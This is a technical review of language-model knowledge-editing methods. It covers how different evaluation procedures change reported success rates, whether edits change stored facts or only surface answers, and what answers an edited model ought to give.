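### The scores under both procedures

The study ran six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, except that MEND didn't work with Llama 3. The version of ROME was the corrected one, r-ROME. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that trains on every token of the new answer. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. The averages, in per cent, were:

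| Dataset | Efficacy, usual test | Efficacy, realistic test | Rewordings, usual test | Rewordings, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

QAEdit is no harder than zsRE under the usual test, and zsRE scores also fall by more than half under the realistic test. Most of the drop therefore comes from the change in test procedure rather than the new dataset.

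Two editors account for much of the drop in scores. GRACE scored at least 98% with the usual test and never more than 4% with the realistic one. WISE ranged from 2% to 52% with the realistic test. Without these two, the averages with the realistic test are about 64% on zsRE, 78% on CounterFact and 56% on QAEdit. ROME, one of the oldest editors in the comparison, scored 69% on QAEdit with Llama 3, while the newer WISE scored 12%. Both scored more than 90% with the usual test.

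### Which choice matters most

The researchers then changed one choice at a time on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions from QAEdit. Their results fit together into a sequence that leads from the usual test to the realistic one. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
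| Add an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Use free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use a language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every editor except GRACE, the last step causes the largest loss. The effect is even clearer without the instruction. ROME scores 95.4% when the tester cuts the output at the right length and 47.8% when the model has to stop by itself, while FT-M falls from 100% to 20.2%. This is probably because these editors optimize the words of the new answer but don't reward stopping after them.

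The instruction lowers scores when the tester cuts off the output, because the prompt no longer matches the one used for the edit. When the model has to stop on its own, the instruction raises the scores of every editor except GRACE, presumably because it prompts the model to give a short answer. GRACE loses almost all of its score because the added words move the model's internal state too far from the stored one.

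After the correct answer, the models repeated themselves or added something irrelevant or false. For example, one answer to a question about when April Fools' Day ends began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

### A thousand edits, one at a time or in batches

The study also tested 1,000 QAEdit edits made in a row to each model, using questions that all three models had originally got wrong. With the realistic test, FT-M averaged 40.5% across the models, and the other five editors averaged 2.8%, based on the paper's table. The paper gives the others' average as 9.3%, but that is roughly the average for all six editors, including FT-M. The usual test again missed much of the failure. On Llama-2, WISE scored 80.2% with the usual test and 19.5% with the realistic one.

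On Llama-3-8b, the editor MEMIT scored highest when all the edits were in one batch, and its score fell sharply with smaller batches. FT-M, by contrast, did best with one edit at a time and got much worse as the batches grew. The researchers suggest that MEMIT benefits from large batches because it works out a separate change for each fact before combining them, whereas FT-M minimizes the total error over the batch and may leave some facts unlearned. Neither editor scored above 30% for 1,000 edits at any batch size, and MEND scored zero at every batch size tried.

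Several of the same researchers later found, in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), that FT-M's weakness came largely from the order of training. Editing code normally trains on one edit until the model has learned it, then moves to the next. The researchers instead went through the whole set of edits several times, as ordinary fine-tuning does. On 1,000 zsRE edits, this raised FT-M's efficacy from 75.3% to 99.7% for Llama 3 and from 41.1% to 100% for Mistral. Larger batches then helped preserve general abilities and only slightly reduced the score on rewordings.

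This method needs all the edits to be available together. If they arrive one by one, Yang and colleagues propose adding each new edit to the earlier ones and training again on the full set, or collecting edits into small groups first. This is practical for many uses, but it is easier than making each edit without access to the earlier ones.

### How far to trust the lower scores

GPT-4o-mini judged each output in the study by comparing it with the question and the correct answer. The researchers chose it over exact matching because it agreed better with human judgment in their checks. However, their instructions to the judge include an example in which the right names appear four times, and they label it incorrect. A model that repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" therefore fails, although a reader would learn the right name. This standard is reasonable for judging whether an answer is usable,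 but harsh for judging whether the edit took effect. The realistic score counts both repetitions and false statements as failures, and the study doesn't report how many there were of each.

Some models may also keep generating text after answering for reasons unrelated to editing. Mistral-7b, for example, is a base model, so it wasn't trained for conversation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2-7b-chat was trained for conversation and had similar problems.

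Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, object to the length of the outputs. Answers in editing datasets usually have fewer than five tokens, but the study's template allows up to 512, and they argue that judging such long outputs against such short answers introduces bias. They graded edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE in three ways:

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | Free generation, judge |
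|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

Teacher forcing also raises the unedited model's score, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the improvement. AlphaEdit gained about 50 points over the unedited model with teacher forcing, 60 with exact match and 50 with the judge. RLEdit gained 48, 54 and 25. The editors rank in the same order under all three grading methods, but the gaps between them differ.

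RLEdit's lower score with the judge is odd, because an answer that matches exactly should also be marked correct by the judge. The judge's score may have been based on more of the output than the exact-match test used. Teacher forcing also gave a misleading result for locality. With teacher forcing, RLEdit appeared to raise the model's score on unrelated questions from 38.2% to 49.2%, but with exact match the score fell slightly, from 16.2% to 14.2%.

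Grading short answers may not require a judge, since *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* found that exact string matching rarely rejected a correct answer. It also found that scoring CounterFact as multiple choice seems to favour MEMIT over other editors, so the grading method can affect the ranking of editors as well as their scores.

*Mirage* presents its results as proof that the problem exists, not as a survey of all editors and models. It tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and leaves out in-context editing, which it acknowledges might do better on question answering. The results therefore don't show how often a much larger model, or one with the new fact in its prompt, would fail to stop.

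### Training the model to finish its answer

If an edited model has learned the answer but expresses it badly, further training on its own outputs should help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EtCon*, test this idea with a method in two stages. The first is a cautious form of fine-tuning that makes the edit. In the second, the model writes several complete answers to each edited question without help, and a reward scores each one for accuracy, format, conciseness and consistent reasoning. Training then favours the answers that scored above the group's average:

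advantage of answer i = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_m) / m

Here Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and m is the number of answers. An output that gives Röntgen's name once can score higher than one that repeats it, which encourages the model to stop.

Li and colleagues also added the second stage to other editors. After edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE, made one at a time, the realistic scores were:

| Editor | Efficacy without second stage | Efficacy with it | Locality without it | Locality with it |
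|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8 | 5.2 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| FT-M | 16.6 | 62.9 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

They conclude that the edits had put the facts into the weights but the models often failed to express them. The small gain for the unedited model supports this, but less firmly than it seems, because this kind of training can only reinforce an answer the model sometimes writes, and an unedited model almost never writes the new one. So the second stage may have strengthened weak edits as well as improved how the model expresses them.

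With both stages, *EtCon* scored 69.4% on zsRE, 59.6% on CounterFact and 75.1% on QAEdit after 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. No other editor in the comparison exceeded 16% on any of the three. Locality stayed within about seven points of the unedited model's.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, try to keep the model's normal way of writing intact during the edit. Their editor, GLIME, also trains on ordinary requests unrelated to the edited facts, each with a better reply y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. It minimizes

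L_pref = −log σ( log P(y⁺ | u) − log P(y⁻ | u) )

where u is the request and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely than the worse one. GLIME also repeats a few earlier edits at each step so that the model doesn't forget them.

After 743 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1, GLIME scored 91.5% with teacher forcing and 67.0% with free generation, while AlphaEdit scored 88.2% and 53.8%. GLIME's lead was about 3 points with teacher forcing and 13 with free generation. With free generation, GLIME preserved fewer unrelated answers, with a locality of 13.3% against 18.7% for AlphaEdit.

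Teacher forcing doesn't always give the higher score. On reworded questions from a corrected version of MQuAKE, AlphaEdit scored 49.7% with teacher forcing and 51.4% with free generation. Jung and colleagues grade free answers by string matching, which may give credit when the right name appears later in a longer output.

### Articles instead of short answers

Even a realistic question-answering test checks only a sentence or so of the model's writing. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) tests edited models on whole passages. In its example, an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model is then asked to write one article about the tower, mentioning its city, country, location and architect, and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands, including nearby landmarks and restaurants. The model writes each article without seeing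 the other, and the two shouldn't contradict each other.

They rated the passages from 1 to 7 on whether the new fact appears, whether other facts remain correct, whether the passages are consistent, and whether they stay on topic and read naturally. People rated 72 passages, and a smaller language model, trained on ratings from GPT-4 and people, rated the rest. These are some of its average ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat after single edits from zsRE and CounterFact:

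| Editor | New fact present | Other facts correct | The two articles agree | Natural writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

The first two ratings are for the article about the edited subject. ROME and MEMIT were best at including the new fact, but they also changed many other facts. Rosati and colleagues call this factual drift and single out these two editors for it, though constrained fine-tuning did about as badly on this model. IKE included the new fact almost as well and kept nearly as many other facts correct as the unedited model did.

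Some of this drift could be correct, because the list of facts to preserve describes the world before the edit and can include the tower's old country. The researchers recognize this, but their score doesn't separate correct changes from damage.

Longer passages from edited models can contain errors that would not show up in a short answer. After MEMIT changed the birthplace of the writer Paul Guimard to Russia, the model described a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s. Another passage attributed the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. After a ROME edit about Benedetto Marcello, the model described him as a jazz musician and gave his parents the surname Jazz.

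Success on the short tests barely predicted the quality of the articles. Scores on those tests correlated at only 0.10 to 0.17 with the ratings for including the new fact, and at −0.08 to 0.05 with the ratings for factual and internal consistency. This may be partly because most edits pass the short tests, so the scores vary little. The human ratings are also uncertain, because the raters often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.35).

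### What researchers do now

By 2026 many researchers knew about the problem, but they had not settled on one procedure:

| Work | Generation | End of the output | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, main scores | Teacher forcing | Length of the answer | Share of matching tokens |
| Jeong and colleagues, extra test | Free | First full stop or new line, at most 32 tokens | Exact match, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |
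| *HoReN* (2026) | Free | Length of the answer | Share of matching tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Free | Where the model stops | Language model as judge |

*HoReN* removes teacher forcing but still cuts the model's output to the length of the correct answer. In the *Mirage* tests, this cut was the most misleading choice for most editing methods.

The extra test by Jeong and colleagues shows that free generation isn't always much harder than teacher forcing. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, their editor KLOD had an efficacy of 99.7% with teacher forcing and 99.6% on 500 cases with free generation. AlphaEdit's efficacy fell from 80.3% to 66.6%. An exact match doesn't allow the name to be repeated within the sentence, so KLOD's answers must have ended without extra text. But the prompts were the same unfinished sentences used for the edits, which are easier for a model than a question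 after an instruction.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same editor and dataset. AlphaEdit's efficacy on zsRE with Llama 3 is 94.5% in its own paper, 78.0% in the exact-match test by Gu and colleagues, and 18.7% in the realistic test by Li and colleagues. The number of edits and the batch size may also differ, so grading may explain only part of the gap.

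## Whether the knowledge changed or only the answer

Suppose an edited model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". The edit may have changed what the model knows about the tower, or it may only have attached the response "Rome" to the tower's name. The two possibilities predict different answers to some questions:

| Prompt after the edit | If the fact changed | If "Rome" is attached to the name |
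|---|---|---|
| The edit prompt, or a rewording that names the tower | Rome | Rome |
| "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" | Italy | France, or "Rome" |
| "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" | 330 metres | Possibly "Rome" |
| A question that describes the tower without naming it | Rome | Paris |
| "The famous tower in Paris is called the" | Some other tower | Eiffel Tower |
| The edit prompt after a text about Paris | Rome | Possibly Paris |

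Efficacy and paraphrase scores come from prompts like those in the top row, where the predictions in both columns are the same. The other rows can distinguish the two cases, but only by comparison with the unedited model, which also fails some questions of this kind about facts it learned in training. The columns describe extremes, and a real edit can fall between them.

### The case for a changed fact

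Meng and colleagues argued that ROME changes a stored fact. They began with causal tracing, their method of adding noise to the subject's name and then restoring one internal state at a time. Let P be the probability of "Paris" without noise, P\* its probability with noise, and P_restored its probability with noise but one state restored. The method measures two effects:

total effect = P − P\*
indirect effect of the state = P_restored − P\*

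If the three probabilities were 60%, 5% and 35%, the noise would lower the probability by 55 points and restoring this one state would raise it by 30. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss. At that token, the MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

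Meng and colleagues then tested the location by editing it. If the middle MLP layers hold the fact, changing it there should also change the model's answers to reworded prompts, without affecting other subjects. ROME's edits met both conditions on CounterFact. They worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had located the fact. Edits to late attention layers made the model repeat the new answer without generalizing.

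Passing both the rewording and neighbourhood tests is better evidence that the model's knowledge changed than efficacy alone. A response tied to one sentence would fail on rewordings, and a general preference for "Rome" would make its answers about the Louvre wrong. But the rewordings all contain the tower's name and the neighbourhood prompts don't, so a response triggered by the name would also pass both tests.

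Informal trials with GPT-2 and GPT-J suggest that an edit is tied to the subject's name. After a ROME edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still completes "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". After an edit that makes French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, the model outputs French when the prompt names him but Spanish when it uses "the founder of Amazon". These are single examples, and the results vary with the wording, but they agree with the larger tests in which edits worked in only one direction or failed when a question referred to the subject indirectly.

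### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

The argument from causal tracing also assumes that an edit works best where the model stores the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked this fact by fact instead of on average. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME in nine different layers. For each fact and layer they compared two numbers:

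rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)
fraction restored = indirect effect / total effect

P_before and P_after are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 2% to 98% has a rewrite score of 0.98. The fraction restored is the causal tracing result for that layer, measured by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at once.

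Edits did not generally work better where tracing suggested the fact was stored. In layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, tracing explained 1.6% of the variation in rewrite scores. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet the edits still succeeded.

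The average rewrite score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. The choice of layer probably explained a large share of that variation mostly because of the failures in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other measures of success, editing methods, models and datasets, so near-maximum scores on one measure are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

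A successful edit in a layer is no evidence that the layer held the old fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed in many layers, whichever layer held the old fact.

Causal tracing finds internal states that carry information about the answer, while an editor changes weights, and the best weights to change need not be in the layers where tracing finds those states. The result therefore doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong, or that MLP layers don't store facts. Hase and colleagues also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the editor had to make the model give the *true* answer despite noise on the subject's name. On this task, tracing results were related to editing success, though the choice of layer still mattered far more.

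An edit can make the model output "Rome" as the tower's location without replacing whatever made it output "Paris". A value added in layer 6 might outweigh information that other layers still supply.

### When the old answer comes back

If the old fact is still in the model, some prompts should bring it back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. They used three kinds of text, all of which mention the old answer. In the tower example, the prompt would mention Paris before asking where the tower is.

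They measured how often the edited model then gave the old answer. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on prompts from CounterFact, with the lowest and highest score over the three kinds of text:

| Editor | Efficacy on the plain prompt | Old answer returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 29–49% |
| MEND | 98.3–100% | 34–35% |
| ROME | 100% | 38–62% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 37–53% |
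| PMET | 94.9–99.5% | 39–70% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 35–73% |

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which the old answer had already come back after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these percentages are higher than they would be for an ordinary sample of edits. This selection should have raised the scores of those three editors most, which makes the high scores of PMET and AlphaEdit more striking.

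To find out how the old answer returns, researchers copied internal states from a run with the added text into a run without it. Copying early-layer states at the last token of the subject made the new answer less likely. Copying later-layer states at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

The logit lens, which shows the words that an internal state favours, gave a similar picture. At the subject's last token, the added text weakened the signal for the new answer in roughly layers 5 to 15, but the old answer still ranked below it. The edit had therefore displaced "Paris" at the place it changed. The old answer entered further on, through a few attention heads in the later layers. (An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from one token to another.)

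Xie and colleagues then switched those heads off:

| Model and editor | Old answer, before → after | New answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |

The heads clearly help to bring the old answer back, but even without them it stayed more likely than the new one.

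Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads encode the original knowledge. They split each head's output matrix into its singular vectors and found that a small set of these vectors combined often pointed to the old answer and rarely to the new one. In one head of Llama 3 edited with ROME, the old answer was among the five most likely words in 64% of cases and the new one in 5%. This difference arises partly because they chose the vectors that contributed most to the old answer.

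A simpler explanation is that the heads could be copying "Paris" from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights, since the added text always mentions the old answer. Even unedited models made more mistakes of this kind in the CounterFact+ tests. Mentioning a third city instead, such as Madrid, could separate the two explanations. If "Madrid" then appeared as often as "Paris" had, the old fact would contribute little to the error.

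Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove information. The model gave the supposedly forgotten answer with a probability of 54%, which fell to 29% when they removed the most important tenth of the singular vectors in the relevant attention heads.

### The new answer where it doesn't belong

The opposite failure, where the new answer appears in response to unrelated questions, is easier to interpret. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in New York, GPT-J also gives "New York" as the tower's colour, which no belief about its location could justify.

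One study tested 1,683 edits with questions about other properties of the edited subject. The unedited GPT-J preferred the true answer to the edit's new answer in 79.7% of cases. This fell to 11.9% after edits with ROME, 17.4% with MEMIT and 27.7% with PMET. ROME's usual scores on the same edits were 99.9 for efficacy, 99.6 for rewordings and 79.5 for neighbours, so they would not have revealed the problem. The damage may be milder in newer models, since Llama 3 did better on FINE-KED after ROME edits, but the questions were also different.

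Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured how probable the new answer becomes on questions where it can't be right. They call the problem editing overfit. In their example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and the model then answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended. These are the average probabilities for GPT-J, in per cent:

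| Editor | Chained question: right answer | Chained question: new answer | Other fact about the subject: right answer | Other fact about the subject: new answer | Same relation, other subject: new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5.2 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| ROME | 18.0 | 41.0 | 1.8 | 54.2 | 2.5 |
| MEMIT | 18.5 | 25.8 | 2.9 | 33.5 | 1.0 |
| ROME with LTI | 17.2 | 11.1 | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.7 |

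After a ROME edit, the model assigns the new answer a probability of 54% on unrelated questions about the same subject but only 2.5% on questions about other subjects. This would be expected if the edit attached the answer to the subject's name. Plain fine-tuning also attached the answer to the relation, and the model then assigns it a probability of 56% on questions about other subjects.

The chained questions also provide evidence that the edit changed the model's knowledge. ROME more than tripled the probability of the right answer, from 5.2% to 18.0%. If the model had learned only to say "Steve Jobs", the edit would not be expected to make the college that Jobs attended a more likely answer. The edit therefore had some of the right consequences, but the new answer itself was more than twice as likely as the right answer to a chained question.

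Zhang and colleagues blame the training goal, which rewards only the new answer to one prompt. Their remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), makes the edited model process the fact more as an unedited model does when the fact is in its prompt. With ROME, LTI cut the rate of the unwanted answer on chained questions from 41.0% to 11.1% and hardly changed the rate of the right one. Much of the overproduction therefore comes from how ROME chooses its new value, rather than from editing in general.

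Wang and colleagues traced the problem to some attention heads in the middle and upper layers, which attend far too strongly to the last token of the subject after an edit. The wrong answer was more probable when attention had shifted more (correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 in two tests). To test whether this shift caused the wrong answers, they replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten neighbouring layers with those from the unedited model. This lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 54% in one test and 90% in the other.

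The edited weights were still in place during this experiment, so the model still held the tower's colour, but the new value had masked it. Wang and colleagues used this finding to design a penalty that limits how much editing changes the attention of the worst-affected heads. On five models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters, the penalty improved the two scores by up to 131% and 296%, while efficacy fell by 0.19%.

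### What the right answers would be

All these tests assume that someone knows the right answers after the edit. For the tower's colour and its new country, that seems safe. Other answers depend on how the tower came to be in Rome:

| Question | If someone moved it there | If Gustave Eiffel's company built it there |
|---|---|---|
| In which country is it now? | Italy | Italy |
| Where was it in 1900? | Paris | Rome |
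| Did it open for the Paris World's Fair of 1889? | Yes | Presumably not |
| Does Paris have an empty site where it used to stand? | Perhaps | No |

The triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) doesn't specify whether the tower moved to Rome or was always there. If a model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower was in 1900, a tester who assumes it moved after that date would mark the answer wrong, while one who assumes it was always in Rome would mark it right.

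In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) treat model editing as a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs when new information contradicts them. That problem has no agreed solution. They list twelve open problems for model editing, several of which concern what answers an edited model should give.

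Many possible worlds can fit the same edit. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the real one, but people often can't say which world that is. Even a simple change can have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, nobody could deduce the new address.

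The larger an edit is, the harder it is to decide how the model should then answer related questions. Hase and colleagues would like a model to accept any edit from a trusted source, and extreme edits are the best test of that. But nobody can write an answer key for the most extreme edits. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear what the Apollo astronauts would have brought back.

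People judge a surprising claim by who makes it and why, but an editing method receives only a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London", with no source or context. Test sets don't specify whether the model should accept the claim or doubt it. Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same news because they started with different beliefs, so a surprising answer from an edited model isn't necessarily a mistake.

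Some consequences of an edit are only probable. If biologists announce that a new species is a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous changes, but experts may disagree about how much. Some test items are also vague. CounterFact treats "actor" as Tom Hanks's only profession, although a web search lists 13.

Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has beliefs to edit. The model learned from text by many authors who disagree, so it may imitate different speakers in different contexts. An edit could then change what one imitated speaker says and leave the others unchanged, which would explain why it fails in some contexts. Later training rewards truthful and consistent answers, which may give a model something closer to beliefs of its own, but nobody knows to what extent. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could therefore be the editing method, a model that was never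 consistent, or a model that imitates its sources.

### A comparison with an exact Bayesian reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world to get an indisputable answer key. They took names and relations from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others. For example, where people studied affected their likely occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about 100,000 facts, with some noise, and trained a language model with 83 million parameters on them. The model memorized more than 90% of the facts.

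The answer key came from a Bayesian model, a program that updates probabilities by the rules of probability theory. For a basic fact it counts sentences:

P(object) = (1 + sentences with this object) / (possible objects + all sentences about the fact)

For a dependent fact, it averages over the possible values of the fact it depends on:

P(dependent fact) = Σ P(dependent fact | basic fact) · P(basic fact)

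An edit counts as new evidence with a stated weight, either 1,000 sentences or just enough to make the new answer 95% probable.

Suppose that only Paris and Rome are possible, and that eight sentences place the tower in Paris. The probability of Rome is then 1/10. An edit worth 170 sentences raises it to 171/180, or 95%. If 80% of landmarks in Rome and 10% of those in Paris have an Italian designer, the probability that the tower's designer was Italian rises from

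0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%

to

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 80% = 76.5%

Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test edits and carried them out with a small LoRA, a method that in other studies had matched editors like ROME. The most telling cases are those in which the edit should also change the most likely answer about a dependent fact. "Agreement" in the table is the share of answers that match the Bayesian model's, and "error" is the average difference between the two probabilities:

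| Fact | Agreement before | Agreement after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The edited relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent relation, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In one case, an edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. Under the rules of the artificial world, this changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new place of study but kept the old occupation.

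An editor that changed only the edited fact would score close to zero on the dependent facts, because their old answers have become wrong. The 1% therefore means that the edits hardly spread. The same edits would look excellent on the usual tests, with perfect efficacy and almost no effect on other subjects.

The model also failed at simple logic. After learning the new place of study, it didn't accept the statement that the sentence giving that place "is true". But its probabilities for negations and for sentences joined by "and" or "or" were about as inconsistent before the edits as after them, so editing didn't cause that inconsistency. Hase and colleagues tried only one editor, and they note that a larger model might do better.

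The Bayesian standard is also open to question, because its formula predicts a dependent fact only from the fact it depends on and ignores sentences that state the dependent fact directly. This is correct in the artificial world, where the place of study determines the odds of the dependent fact. In the real world, someone who learned that the tower stands in Rome would still have thousands of texts that name a French company as its builder. Concluding that the designer was probably Italian would be a poor inference, and a model that kept its old answer might be more rational.

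### Editing with events instead of triples

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, propose removing the ambiguity by describing what happened. They start from the facts that stay true during an edit, which they call the deduction anchor. After the edit, the model should believe whatever follows from the anchor and the edit together.

If the anchor contains no old facts, almost nothing follows from the edit. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't imply that the tower is in Italy unless "Rome is in Italy" is in the anchor. If the anchor keeps every old fact that doesn't directly contradict the edit, too much follows. It would contain both "Rome is in Italy" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France", so the edit would imply both that the tower is now in Italy and that Rome is now in France. In formal logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so the edit would no longer have a definite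 meaning.

Liu and colleagues expected a language model to become less certain when given a claim that conflicts with what it has learned, because it can't treat every claim as true at once. They tested this by telling models that one city is near another city in a different country, then asking which country the first city is in. The models became less certain, and the drop was apparently larger in models that reason better.

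Describing an edit as an event can make clear which related facts change and which stay the same. "In 2030, engineers took the Eiffel Tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome" implies that the tower is in Italy now, that it was in Paris in 1900 and that Rome hasn't moved. To build the EvEdit benchmark, Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to discard the CounterFact edits that couldn't happen in the future and to write an event description for each of the rest. They also had it write five questions per edit, including one that the description doesn't settle, for which the right answer is "I don't know".

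Their own method, Self-Edit, has the model write questions about the event and answer them with the description in view. It then fine-tunes the model to recite the event before each answer. An automatic grader scored how well the output agreed with the event and how natural it sounded, from 0 to 1. For single edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, tested by text completion, the scores were:

| Method | Agreement, answerable questions | Agreement, open questions | Naturalness, answerable questions |
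|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| ROME | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| MEMIT | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Self-Edit | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Event description in the prompt | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

ROME and MEMIT barely improved on the unedited model and made its text worse. They had to use triples that GPT-3.5 extracted from each event, a use their designers did not intend. Putting the event's description in the prompt worked best, as it did for ripple effects. But with 59 events in the prompt, its score fell to 0.43, while Self-Edit still scored 0.50.

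Self-Edit rarely recognized which questions the event left open. Its "I don't know" answers were right about 28% to 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, since one question in five was open. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a short description can leave consequences undecided. For example, the sentence about the engineers leaves open what now stands on the old site in Paris.

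### Edits that describe real changes

Real updates avoid much of this trouble. When a country gets a new prime minister, anyone can look up the new one's party, spouse and age, so nobody has to imagine the most similar possible world. If engineers really did move the tower, we could learn from news reports what happened to the site. Hase and colleagues suggest testing editing methods on facts that became true after a model's training data ends, so that the data can't already contain them. MQuAKE-T and WikiBigEdit use real changes in a similar way.

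Real updates also match the purpose of editing better. Most tests replace a true answer with a false one, although users would mainly want the reverse. Hase and colleagues report that earlier work found inserting falsehoods easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so success on CounterFact may overstate how well an editor repairs errors.

However, recent news may not represent the errors that most need correcting, such as old misunderstandings that a model has absorbed from many texts. As models improve, their remaining errors are also in harder subjects, where it takes an expert to work out what follows from a correction. Real updates also provide weaker evidence about an editing method if the model could have guessed the answer. For example, a model that correctly names the new prime minister's party may have known the politician's party before the edit. A false edit avoids that problem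 for the edited fact, but testers must then decide what else would be true if the edit were.
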